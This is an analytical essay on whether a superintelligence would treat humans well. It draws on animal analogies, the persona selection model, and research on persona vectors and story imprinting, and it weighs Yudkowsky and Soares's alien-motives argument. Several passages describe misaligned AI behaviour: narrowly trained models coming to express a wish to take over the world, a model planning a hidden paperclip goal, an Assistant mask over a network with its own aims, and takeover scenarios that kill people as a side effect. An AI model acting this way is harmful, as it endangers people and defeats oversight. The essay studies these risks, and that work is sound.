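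Extinction figures look much milder. *Circling the drain* (2022) reports that biologists have recorded a little under 700 vertebrate species as extinct, or extinct in the wild, in about 520 years. That is roughly 1% of known vertebrate species, although many losses have surely gone unnoticed. Since the 1850s, about 2% of marine mammal species have died out, but the total weight of wild marine mammals has dropped by about 70%. A species can survive while most of its members disappear, so a prediction that humanity would survive a superintelligence leaves largely open how people would fare.

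Most of this destruction needed no hostility. A rancher who burns a forest for pasture isn't trying to harm the monkeys that live there. Habitat loss is the most worrying of the animal comparisons because it assumes so little about the psychology of the stronger side. To harm people in the same way, an AGI would only need to want a great deal of land or energy and to care too little about people to leave them enough.

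Indifference is often harmless. People ignore most of what lives in the sea, and much of it survives anyway. An AI whose only goal was to prove theorems on one computer might never disturb anyone, while one whose goal was to get as much computing power as possible might cover farmland with solar panels and data centres. The comparison therefore depends on the AI having large-scale goals.

### Factory farming

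People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, roughly eleven for every person alive. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), that was about 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by only 0.87%. The total excludes fish, which the UN's statisticians count by weight. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that it also excludes the male chicks that the egg industry kills. Our World in Data also cites a Sentience Institute estimate that about 74% of land livestock, some 23 billion animals at any one time, live on factory farms, though the institute warns that this estimate is very uncertain.

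People harm wild animals by taking their habitat, but they harm farm animals by using the animals themselves. Farming has made chickens extremely numerous without giving them good lives. An AGI would farm humans in this way only if it wanted something that human bodies produce and had no easier way to get it. It would not eat meat, but it might want human labour until robots could do the same jobs, and it could obtain that labour by force. The more capable it became, the less it would need human labour or anything else from human bodies, so factory farming is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would treat people.

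Factory farming is better evidence about the people an AGI would learn from than about the AGI itself. Many people who buy cheap chicken also dislike cruelty to animals, and some know how the chicken lived. They know a norm against cruelty but don't follow it when following it costs money. Whether AIs pick up the same habit from human text depends on how developers train them. Factory farming may also be a closer comparison for what humans could do to AIs, if AIs turn out to have interests. Companies now own AIs, copy them in large numbers for profit, and retire them when something more productive comes along.

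### Chimpanzees and conservation

*Are We Their Chimps?* (2025), an online essay, draws a hopeful conclusion from the comparison with apes. It predicts that a sufficiently capable AI with access to enough human knowledge would identify with humans. Such an AI would see humans as its precursors, somewhat as people see chimpanzees, and would share memories with people through conversation. The essay also predicts that intelligent systems will want to preserve themselves, and that an AI that identified with humans would want to preserve them too.

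When a reader remarked that chimpanzees don't have many rights, the author cited Jane Goodall, who began studying wild chimpanzees in what is now Tanzania in 1960 and spent decades campaigning for them. Goodall's example shows that a member of the stronger species can devote a life to the weaker one. But the reader doubted that she did so because she was especially intelligent, since top mathematicians do not reliably become conservationists.

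The author replied that people have limited attention and must choose which causes to take up, while a superintelligence might have room for all of them. Another reader thought the trouble was that people care much more about other things, and would happily trade away chimpanzees' welfare, numbers and freedom to get them. Closer attention would help if chimpanzees suffered mainly because people forgot about them, but a logging company can know exactly how many live in a forest and still cut it down because it wants the timber.

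People have known for well over a century that chimpanzees are their relatives, and now know that the two species share about 98% of their DNA. Yet chimpanzees have only a few devoted human advocates, and their forests are shrinking. If an AGI felt the same kinship with humans, humans could expect similar treatment.

Other readers questioned whether identifying with humans would make an AI care about them. Murderers identify as human, so identification isn't enough. It isn't necessary either, because an AI could value people while regarding them as entirely separate from itself. One reader concluded that developers should aim directly at an AI that cares about people, without relying on any sense of kinship. The author, who is vegan, thought it natural for a mind with a deep understanding of suffering to pursue its goals without harming beings it sympathises with. But this assumes the AI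 would have sympathy, which the argument was meant to establish. Another reader preferred to think of today's language models as the superintelligence's chimpanzees and of humans as its gods, and added that humanity's gods have had little success in getting people to do what they want.

Even successful conservation might fall short of what people would want for themselves. Most whaling countries gave up commercial whaling by the late 1980s, by which time they had cheap substitutes for whale oil. Greenspoon and colleagues find that marine mammals have increased moderately in recent decades, but not nearly enough to make up for earlier losses. Conservationists also usually protect populations rather than individuals, so a ranger may shoot deer to save a wood. An AGI that valued humans this way might make sure humanity survived without caring much what happened to any particular person.

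### Pets and partners

All the world's dogs together weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals, according to an estimate that Our World in Data considers high. By this measure, dogs have done far better living with people than wolves have done living independently. Dogs have done well because people enjoy their company and have bred them over many generations to be more enjoyable. High intelligence alone would not make an AGI enjoy human company. If an AGI did enjoy it, people might live comfortably, but a dog's owner also decides what the dog eats, whether it breeds and when the vet puts it down. Humans in that position would have lost control of their future even if they were happy.

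Species can also live together because each is useful to the other, which biologists call mutualism. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves roam close to their young, which the wolves could easily kill. The leading explanation is that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and the wolves keep other predators away, which doesn't require the wolves to feel anything for the young monkeys. Mutualism can also last when the difference in power is much larger. Humans could wipe out honeybees, but they look after the bees because they pollinate crops.

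But this kind of safety lasts only while the weaker side remains the cheapest source of what it supplies. People kept many horses to pull ploughs and carts, and far fewer once tractors and lorries could do the work for less. Humans would lose the kind of protection bees have once machines could supply AIs with electricity, chips and repairs more cheaply, even if the AIs were as friendly as before.

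### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, uses a comparison between humans, that of a mother and her baby. In August 2025 he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that smart AIs would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He therefore thought that people should give AIs maternal instincts instead of trying to dominate them. Rogelberg (2025) quotes him in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* as saying that the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

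A mother gets up when her baby cries partly because, over millions of years, parents who responded to their young left more descendants. The baby did not create this instinct, and an AGI would not inherit it. Hinton accepts this, since he is asking companies to build the instinct in. His comparison shows that a capable mind can organise its life around a helpless one, which gives developers a goal but no method for reaching it.

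Hinton also gave a reason to think the instinct would last. Most AI mothers, he said, would not want to get rid of it, because they would not want people to die. This reasoning does not depend on the analogy with mothers, because any agent deciding whether to change its values judges the change by the values it already has. A mother, for example, would refuse a pill that stopped her caring about her child. If this is right, an AGI that truly cared about people might go on caring after it gained power, which is the hardest degree of commitment to secure. But by the same reasoning, it would also preserve any mistake that developers had made in the instinct.

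Parental instincts can be misdirected because they respond to signals. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick gapes and calls in the right way. Similarly, an AI whose care responded to smiles and thanks might learn to produce smiles and thanks regardless of how this affected people.

It is also a stretch to say that babies control their mothers, since a baby can wake its mother at night but doesn't decide where the family lives. TechCentral.ie reports that Hinton was still repeating the idea in February 2026, saying that people need AI mothers and not AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". The article objects that he treats care as feminine, though his proposal would work just as well with devoted fathers. A more serious problem is that people may need to be able to fire an AI. If an AI mother's instinct came out slightly wrong and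 she was too powerful to dismiss, nobody could correct her. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to put safety first for the same reason.

### An octopus and a bear

Some people hope that if humans treat AIs gently, AIs will be gentle in return. Carlsmith describes Craig Foster, a burnt-out filmmaker who approached an animal in this spirit. Foster dived every day in a kelp forest off South Africa, where he got to know an octopus. She watched him warily from her den until one day she reached out and touched his hand. Later she would ride on his hand and rest on his chest while he stroked her.

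The other man was Timothy Treadwell. A grizzly bear killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. He had said repeatedly that he would die for the bears, and he had refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. Both men were gentle, but Foster had much less to fear, since an octopus of that kind could hardly have killed him. The octopus's trust in Foster doesn't show how she would have treated him if she had been stronger than he was.

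Treadwell also had years of experience suggesting that the bears would tolerate him. That experience was evidence about most days with most bears, but it didn't help him on the day a bear killed him. People who rely on an AI's good record face a similar problem if the AI was always too weak to do serious harm.

Carlsmith does not think Treadwell was wrong to care about the bears. He thinks they are fellow creatures even if they do not "bow back". He also says where the comparison with AI fails. Werner Herzog, who made a film about Treadwell, saw no understanding in the bears' faces, whereas a superintelligence might understand a person better than that person's friends or therapist do. That understanding would not guarantee concern, since a con artist can also understand people well. Unlike bears, AIs also learn from human text, and later models may be trained on records of how people treated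 earlier ones, so kindness could have some effect even if no AI feels grateful for it.

### Why not a golden retriever?

A speaker can usually find an animal that suits the point. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) discusses the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison of making an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming but could tear your face off when it grows up. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows that an AI could turn on the people who raised it, but objects that the comparison gives listeners a vivid picture of this happening and no reason to think it likely. He adds that people who worry about AI are quick to criticize comparisons to toasters or Google Maps, and he wants them to be as strict with their own.

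In April 2025, Rogelberg notes, Hinton described AI as a cute tiger cub that people should worry about unless they could be very sure it would not want to kill them once grown. By August he was comparing AI to a mother. The second comparison is consistent with the first because it offers a remedy for the danger he had warned about. But neither comparison helps predict which kind of AI developers are likely to produce.

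It is debatable whether the golden retriever is as good a comparison as the chimpanzee. One objection in the online discussion of Barnett's post was that dog breeders start with an animal whose main traits they know and change it a little at a time, while AI developers have no such starting point. The reply was that developers can show a network the right response in billions of cases, which no breeder could do for a dog. This exchange is useful, and it moves the discussion from dogs to training methods, which is the kind of argument Barnett wants more of.

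Another reader objected that Barnett had no real alternative to reasoning by analogy. Barnett had described future AIs that people shape and live alongside, and had called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. The reader pointed out that these AIs do not exist yet either, and that it isn't obvious why a trend should continue smoothly instead of speeding up or breaking off. In the reader's view, Barnett was also drawing an analogy, from today's AIs to future ones, and was less open about it than someone who compares AIs to chimpanzees.

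I think this objection is partly right but a little unfair to Barnett, who had said his picture was an illustration, not an argument. Today's AIs are better evidence about a future AGI than any animal is, because developers will probably build later systems using at least some of the same methods. The weakness of extrapolating from them is that an AGI might be far more powerful than any system people have observed.

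### From possibility to probability

Estimating a probability from the animal comparisons requires deciding what to count. Humans look fairly harmless if the count is by species, since they have driven only a small share of known vertebrates to extinction and barely notice most of the life in the sea. They look ruinous to wild mammals if the measure is weight, and worse still if it is individual land animals in their care, most of which live on factory farms. All three accurately describe the same behaviour, and the analogy doesn't show which of them a superintelligence's treatment of humans would resemble.

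A superintelligence's greater capability would not by itself determine whether it destroyed people. Better technology would make it easier for people to exterminate jellyfish, but also easier to keep them away from swimmers. Similarly, an AGI in conflict with people might find it easier both to destroy them and to get what it wanted somewhere else. Its choice would depend on how difficult each option was and on whether it cared what happened to people.

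These cases also provide much less independent evidence of how powerful minds treat weaker ones than the number of species suggests, because humans are the stronger party in nearly all of them. The fates of whales, hens, dogs and bees reflect the habits of a single species that eats meat, needs farmland and likes dogs, and an AGI might have none of these traits.

The comparisons can still refute sweeping claims. The example of the rancher and the monkeys shows that powerful agents can harm others without hating them, and Goodall's work with chimpanzees shows that the strong sometimes serve the weak. An AGI could therefore ruin people without malice, or make sacrifices to look after them. To say how likely either outcome is, we would need to know what an AGI would want, and the best evidence about that comes from how developers make it.

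## The argument that an AGI would inherit human culture

Developers make today's leading AIs largely out of human writing, and some people think this tells us most of what we need to know. In their view an AGI would be less like a new species than like a child who had grown up among people. The argument runs as follows:

1. What a mind is like depends mostly on what it learns, not on what it is made of.
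2. AIs learn from human text and from human feedback on their behaviour.
3. They then work inside human institutions, such as companies, markets and courts.
4. So they will share much of human culture.

### Mind children

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human culture to pass from one generation of machines to the next once it no longer needed human bodies to carry it. The economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson reused the phrase in his 2023 Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He argues that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants", not aliens who happen to live alongside us. He says people want AIs that can share their world, so they are giving them tendencies to express and value things like love, laughter, art, markets, law and democracy. He expects those AIs to pass the same tendencies on when they help to build better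 ones.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay about the bears argued in the comments that truly alien minds would come from a separate evolutionary history, with their own languages and customs. The reader saw minds as mostly software that a culture installs, so an alien mind would need an alien culture, and AI developers are only building new hardware for software that people already run. Another reader objected that language merely expresses thought, and that people never put most of their thoughts into words. The first replied that a network can infer thoughts from words much as it can infer the shape of a room from flat photographs, and that children have no direct access to their parents' thoughts either.

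Scott Viteri's *Nature < Nurture for AIs* makes the bolder claim that a sufficiently capable AI's training would matter more than its hardware. He imagines an AI with something like a human childhood, including a loving family and other children to play with, and expects most people who work on AI alignment to think it would still turn out alien. He disagrees, mainly because he thinks few kinds of mind work well. The most competent AIs use nearly the same design, and accurate image-recognition networks tend to develop the same internal parts, such as detectors for curves. He thinks values might converge too, because they are built out of concepts. For example, an AI can't want paperclips without a concept of a paperclip.

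He would expect octopuses, for example, to have reasonably human values by the time they invented the kind of network behind today's language models. They would have needed chip factories, worldwide supply chains and some way of setting prices, all of which require huge numbers of strangers to cooperate. He thinks cooperation on this scale is closely related to a widening of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count for their own sake.

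This is a different argument, since the octopuses inherit nothing from humans. The step from concepts to values is also weak. A whaler and a conservationist share the concept of a whale but value whales differently, and the whaler may know more about them. Viteri concedes that one can imagine a civilisation of paperclip-makers that cooperates very well. He also expects the pressure towards good values to arrive too late to protect people, because an AI may become smart before it becomes wise, and may kill people in that period and later regret it.

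Barnett, who asked why nobody compares AI to a golden retriever, relies more on the third step. He expects people to shape AIs to fill jobs that humans do now, so the AIs will arrive fluent in human languages and concepts. He then expects people to inspect the AIs and choose among them, and customers to want ones they can trust. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, an online thread he began in 2020, he predicts that even AIs whose goals conflict with ours will probably seek legal rights, get jobs and trade instead of overthrowing governments. He would expect the same of people genetically engineered to be smarter than everyone else.

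### From predicting text to playing a character

None of these versions explains in much detail how culture gets from text into an AI's behaviour. The most developed account is in *The Persona Selection Model* by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

The process begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has secretly wanted for years. To continue this story, a network needs some model of what each of them wants and believes. A pretrained Claude model had David write a lukewarm reference. To predict millions of such documents, a network has to learn to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots.

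Developers then give the network a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and have it continue the Assistant's part. Even without further training, a few sample conversations are enough to produce a rudimentary chatbot. According to Marks and colleagues, each answer that developers approve in post-training shifts the network's representation of the Assistant toward the sort of character who would give that answer in that situation.

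One can write this as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid x, c')\,P(c')}$$

Here $c$ is a possible character, $x$ is what the user wrote, and $y$ is the answer in the training data. $P(c)$ is the probability of that character before the example, and the left side is its probability afterwards. The sum runs over all possible characters.

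Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant is either a decent programmer, with 95% probability, or a malicious one, with 5%. The malicious one inserts a security hole into a program 60% of the time, and the decent one does so by accident 2% of the time. One example of insecure code that nobody asked for raises the probability of the malicious character from 5% to about 61%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both characters might supply it 90% of the time, and the probability would stay at 5%.

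Experimental results roughly fit this argument. A model trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. When researchers changed the training prompts so that the user requested the insecure code, the model did not become broadly malicious. A model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century.

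The Assistant also sometimes inherits human traits that no developer would want. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started another Claude model's reasoning with a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model finished it with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. The network probably learned it from writing about dangerous AI, where it is a stock example.

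### What researchers find inside the models

If the Assistant is one of the characters a network learned from text, researchers should find parts of it in the network before post-training begins. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four traits in OLMo-3, a small open model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They asked each copy to continue some texts about a man called Alex who means to cause harm, and others about a harmless Alex. They recorded the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, and subtracted one average from the other:

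$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

The result, $v$, is a direction in the space of the network's possible activity. If adding a multiple of $v$ while the network writes makes its answers more cruel, then $v$ plays some part in producing cruelty and doesn't merely accompany it.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable directions after only 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from these early copies still worked on the finished chatbot. The direction for evil reached full strength quickly, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers made evil responses harder to bring out, but adding the old direction could still produce them. They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". They saw a similar pattern in a second model with different training data. Both models are far smaller than the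 leading ones, so the exact timing may differ in those.

Other findings also support this argument. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can detect emotional content in a network's activity equally well before and after post-training. Marks and colleagues describe work on a version of GPT-4o that became malicious after narrow training. The internal feature that most strongly controlled its malice was also active when the network processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Researchers in a separate study found that the default Assistant sits close to helpful, professional human types along a line already present in the pretrained network.

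These results are good evidence for the second step of the argument, because an AI seems to build its manner and traits from human material. However, Marks and colleagues point out that the evidence may be biased. Features that come from human text may be easier for humans to interpret, so current methods could miss anything alien in the network.

### Which humans does it take after?

Hanson's list of what AIs will inherit is flattering. Human text also contains blackmail notes, racist pamphlets and advice on beating children, and an AI could learn from any of it. The reader who thought that alien minds need an alien culture accepted this, and held that an AI could be perfectly human and still be far more dangerous than Hitler.

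Researchers have begun to test which people an AI comes to resemble. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), they used a language model to write 6,000 short stories about human characters, then trained GPT-4.1 to produce them. In 100 of the stories, someone insults a helpful adviser, who responds with subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The researchers then had ordinary conversations with the model about subjects such as medicine and home safety. After the training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude, up from 0.3% before, and in none where the user stayed polite.

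In another experiment, a different model was trained on stories about humans who gave good advice about spreadsheets, while the narration hinted through their posture and hesitations that they disliked the work. The trained model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks for itself, so it had picked up an attitude that no character stated. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters had no significantly greater effect.

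The model also copied some characters more than others. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the Assistant mostly adopted the helpful characters' habit. The researchers then wrote stories in which people argued about ethics, with small clues to where they had studied, such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup. When the characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first, the model took that side in 54.8% of its free-form answers, compared with 21.1% when those characters argued for helping people alive today.

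This complicates the persona account, as *Story Imprinting* acknowledges, because a story about somebody called Alex gives the network no direct evidence about who the Assistant is. It also complicates the idea that an AI would inherit human culture as a whole. An Assistant trained to be polite and learned may take after polite, learned people, including their faults. If so, it might pick up bad habits more readily from a respected doctor with a private prejudice than from a cartoon villain. However, the experiments used small sets of artificial stories, and in one set of tests on a pretrained model, the effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed in ordinary text.

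Developers might design the persona an AGI inherits rather than leave it to chance. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes replacing the "random mix of inherited pretraining personas" with one that developers have designed. A program follows a written constitution to write short first-person reflections in this persona's voice, and the developers insert them into ordinary documents throughout pretraining. The network still learns about the world from the documents, but it is supposed to learn its values from the reflections. If this works, an AGI could know human culture but take its commitments from a constitution written by a few people at one company.

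### Knowing and caring

The inheritance argument explains well how an AI could learn human norms. To predict the text of a murder trial, a network must model what jurors think of poisoning. It must also model the poisoner, and pretraining scores both predictions by the same measure. Nothing in pretraining makes the network adopt the jurors' values over the poisoner's.

Barnett spent dozens of hours testing GPT-4 and judged it more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans, even on bizarre thought experiments that almost certainly weren't in its training text. He grants that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but thinks it more plausible that good behaviour generalises in AIs in the same natural way as in people.

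The thought experiments show that GPT-4 wasn't just reciting answers, but they can't show that it cared, since it gave up nothing by answering well. Barnett is right that a secret motive needs explaining and that nobody should assume one without evidence. But an AI that doesn't care isn't necessarily lying. It might have a habit of giving decent answers, with nothing to keep the habit going in situations unlike those in its training.

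Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that bears on where something like caring could come from. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and give the model a harmless puzzle about dice if it lands heads, or the task of writing a program to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the finished model leaned towards whichever result led to the task it preferred. The pretrained version typically gave each result about a 50% chance.

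The pretrained network had learned from its training text that people condemn mass poisoning, but this did not affect its predictions of how the coin would land. Post-training added a preference strong enough to appear even when the model was writing the user's words. Such a preference is slightly more than knowledge of what people condemn, but much less than concern for the people who would drink the poisoned water. The result also suggests that the preference depended on what developers chose to reward and did not come automatically from the training text.

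### The actor and the role

The Assistant might have excellent values while the network that plays it has aims of its own, just as an actor playing Hamlet could make the prince demand higher pay for actors. At one extreme, some people picture the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network resembles a computer's operating system, which runs a program without having any aims. Marks and colleagues are unsure which picture is closer to the truth.

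They also describe possibilities in between. Suppose a company trains its model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies about knowing them. Or it could switch from Alice to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the subject comes up. Bob honestly doesn't know and Alice never gets the question, so neither character lies, but the company's customers are still deceived. Both characters could have inherited ordinary human honesty without making the whole system honest.

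An AI might inherit plots from human culture as well as characters. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, for example, a mild chemistry teacher becomes a drug lord. If a network models its conversations as part of a story like that, it may generate a sincerely kind Assistant for years and then, still following human culture, generate the turn to wrongdoing that is typical of such stories.

Outside chats, finished models mostly behave like pretrained ones, with no sign of a consistent agent pursuing a goal. For example, when researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. Marks and colleagues treat this behavior as evidence against the strongest versions of the shoggoth view, though a network that had reasons to hide its aims might behave the same way. They say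 that their observations overall don't settle the matter.

Reinforcement learning could also weaken the link between an AI and the characters in its training text. The program AlphaZero learned chess without human games to copy, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from culture. In language models, however, Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse existing characters where it can, because that is easier than building a new agent. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes.

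How much new behaviour post-training teaches is unclear. In one study, language models struggled to learn codes that were rare in their pretraining text, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. In another, small models seemed to acquire real skill at chess puzzles from scratch. Developers are doing much more post-training than they used to, and Marks and colleagues expect this to make finished models less like their pretrained versions. For a system that directly ran hundreds of factories, few human characters might be useful to imitate. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this was only their impression.

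### What children have that AIs lack

The first step of the argument is that minds depend mostly on what they learn. Children are the best example, but they also have inborn instincts that help them learn from other people. Babies look for faces, toddlers are often upset when someone else cries, and teenagers copy the people they admire. Two children can grow up in the same house under the same rules, and one may learn the rules perfectly without minding who gets hurt when they are broken, a difference that upbringing alone doesn't explain.

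Training makes a language model copy people, so it doesn't need an instinct to do so. But people wrote its training text for readers who already had social instincts. Telling a child to imagine how another boy feels works partly because the child already cares a little. The same instruction might teach an AI only that adults say this to children.

Defenders of the argument can reply that text records instincts too. A network can't predict letters of condolence very well without modelling grief, so it might also inherit a working copy of human emotions. A study cited in *Story Imprinting* gives this some support. Researchers identified patterns for emotions in a network as it processed stories about human characters, and strengthening these patterns changed the Assistant's preferences. So at least some of what a model learns about human feelings affects its own choices, whether or not it feels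 anything.

The inheritance is probably uneven, however. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares how models and people choose their own goals while learning. Most of the models chose differently from the people, and telling them to act as human participants had little effect. The gap remained when nonsense words replaced the names of the goals and actions. People rarely write down why they practised one thing before another, so models may learn this part of human psychology poorly from text. Viteri also concedes that large pretrained models are "pretty alien", although he expects further training to bring them closer to people.

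### Working among people

The third step gives AIs a reason to behave well, and Barnett is probably right that customers and employers will reject many AIs that don't. But as with breeding, people can select only for what they can observe. A foreign banker can live in a country for thirty years, obey its laws and enjoy its food without adopting its religion. The institutions around him require him to follow their rules but have little reason to check whether he believes in them.

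Barnett expects AIs to share human social and moral concepts even when they don't share human preferences. He would be happy to give such AIs some control over the future, just as he would give it to human children who grew up to disagree with him. His conclusion is therefore weaker than it first appears, because an AI could understand promises, and keep them in business, while wanting a future that most people would hate.

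Institutions also change with the people in them. If AIs came to do most of the work in a bank, a newspaper or a court, new AIs would learn its customs mainly from other AIs. The institution would still have its name and rulebook, but the culture it passed on would increasingly be the AIs' own.

### Are AIs our descendants?

Hanson's claim that AIs are literally our descendants depends on how he defines genes. He counts as your genes whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour, and says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. On this definition, people pass on their genes by building AIs that value art and law. He infers that anyone who instinctively wants to fight AIs for being strange is making a "huge evolutionary mistake", because natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants.

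*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about how ideas spread, objects that this confuses two kinds of inheritance. People carry DNA, ideas and gut bacteria, each with its own line of descent. The post says that the bacteria people excrete would count as their descendants by Hanson's definition. AIs will inherit human ideas but not human DNA, so people who resist them are not making an evolutionary mistake, because they belong to one lineage that is competing with another.

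The word "descendant" is reasonable if it only means that AIs carry on a culture. A monastery can last for a thousand years although its monks have no children, and today's monks can reasonably be called the heirs of the first ones. But natural selection didn't give people an instinct to love cultural heirs as they love their children. One of Hanson's readers suggested imagining animals that adopt infants at random from the whole population. These animals would raise more young than their neighbours, but the habit wouldn't spread, because the adopted infants wouldn't carry the genes for it.

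Even if evolution favoured caring about AIs, people wouldn't have to care about them. Contraception means people pass on fewer copies of their genes, but hardly anyone thinks it is a mistake for that reason alone. Hanson, who thinks much of the hostility to AIs comes from an instinctive fear of outsiders, can still argue that AIs deserve a welcome, but that argument would have to rest on what AIs are like and what they would do.

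He also accepts that they may be very different from us. He writes that natural selection favours an instinct to favour descendants, "even those who differ greatly from you". He wants people to free AIs to choose what they become, and expects those AIs to create still more spectacular kinds of minds. If descendants can differ this much, we can infer much less about how AIs would treat humans from the claim that they descend from us. Modern Italians are cultural descendants of the Romans and kept their alphabet, but gave up gladiators and household gods. The loss of the household gods might have appalled a pious Roman. Unlike the Romans, though, people alive today may have to live at the mercy of their AI descendants, whatever those descendants become.

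Hanson's comparison between AI and space travel has the same weakness. He argues that it would be foolish to ban people from leaving Earth for fear that their descendants would outnumber and threaten those who stayed. But the first settlers would have human instincts as well as human books, while AIs would have only the equivalent of the books.

It is also uncertain how much culture would survive from one generation of AIs to the next. If each generation kept 95% of the commitments it received, fewer than half would remain after fourteen generations. Computers can copy files perfectly, so AIs could preserve much more if their designers wanted them to. But Hanson expected AIs to receive human values because people want AIs they can live with. An AI designing a successor to run a mine might not have that reason to make it appreciate music or democracy.

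Barnett explains more carefully how values could pass along the chain. He argues that judging work is usually easier than doing it, so people could check an AI slightly smarter than themselves and train it to behave well. That AI could then help them check a smarter one, and so on. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in Barnett's thread that by this reasoning the primitive GPT-2 could have supervised GPT-4 through a series of intermediate models. He recalled that in experiments, such a series had helped with chess puzzles but hadn't helped at all in teaching a model which chatbot answers people prefer.

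### How far the inheritance goes

The inheritance argument makes it very likely that an AGI trained roughly as AIs are today would know human norms. It also gives some reason to expect the AGI to follow many of them in familiar situations, although much of this would be due to post-training and to the people who would punish it for breaking them. Whether it would care about others is much less certain. The evidence about personas suggests that an AI can acquire traits that guide its behaviour in new situations. These could include kindness or spite, since the training text contains plenty of both.

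The argument is least useful for predicting whether an AGI would keep its commitments after gaining power. Human writing contains few examples of someone who held unlimited power over everyone else and used it gently, but many stories about rulers whom power corrupted. An AGI could also face situations that no human has, such as working alongside thousands of copies of itself. Marks and colleagues note that some traits they want in an AI, such as being comfortable with people switching it off, are rare in fiction, and they suggest that developers write new characters who have them.

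## The argument that its motives would be alien

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, accept that AIs learn a great deal from human text, but they expect very little of it to end up in what an AI wants. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the best-known case for thinking that a superintelligence would be a stranger to us. Its central argument has two premises:

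1. AIs that developers make by machine learning will have alien motives, a tangle of odd drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour in training.
2. A superintelligence with alien motives will bring catastrophe, because it will be able to take over the world and will then turn it into something people would find worthless.

Neither premise requires the AI to hate anyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect, much as monkeys do when a rancher clears their forest.

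In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith criticises the book's argument and calls a motive human-like if it is built out of human concepts, even if no human has ever had it. By this standard, an AI that wanted to fill the world with paperclips, in the ordinary sense of the word, would have a human-like motive and still be a disaster. An alien motive would be harder to spot. It might lead to the same behaviour as "helping the user" in every conversation that developers scored, yet correspond to nothing that people have a word for. Developers might notice the difference only when the motive led the AI to do something else.

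### The range of possible minds

Yudkowsky argues that human minds occupy a tiny part of an enormous space of possible minds. All people, from Quakers to concentration camp guards, have much the same kind of brain, the same hormones and a helpless infancy, but an AI has none of these. According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent mind could care nothing for love, fairness or an animal's pain. The size of the space of possible minds is supposed to make this likely.

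But nobody picks minds at random. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, but newspapers contain almost none because of how newspapers are produced. According to a reader's summary of his post *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks learning systems differ mainly because they learn from different data, and today's AIs learn from human data.

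In *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human data does make an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but not by enough. They compare this to a million monkeys trying to type the works of Shakespeare. Asking for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the monkeys' typing errors would improve the odds astronomically, but the monkeys would still have no realistic chance. On a keyboard with 26 letters and a space, a monkey would need about 200 trillion attempts on average to type even the play's opening words, "Who's there".

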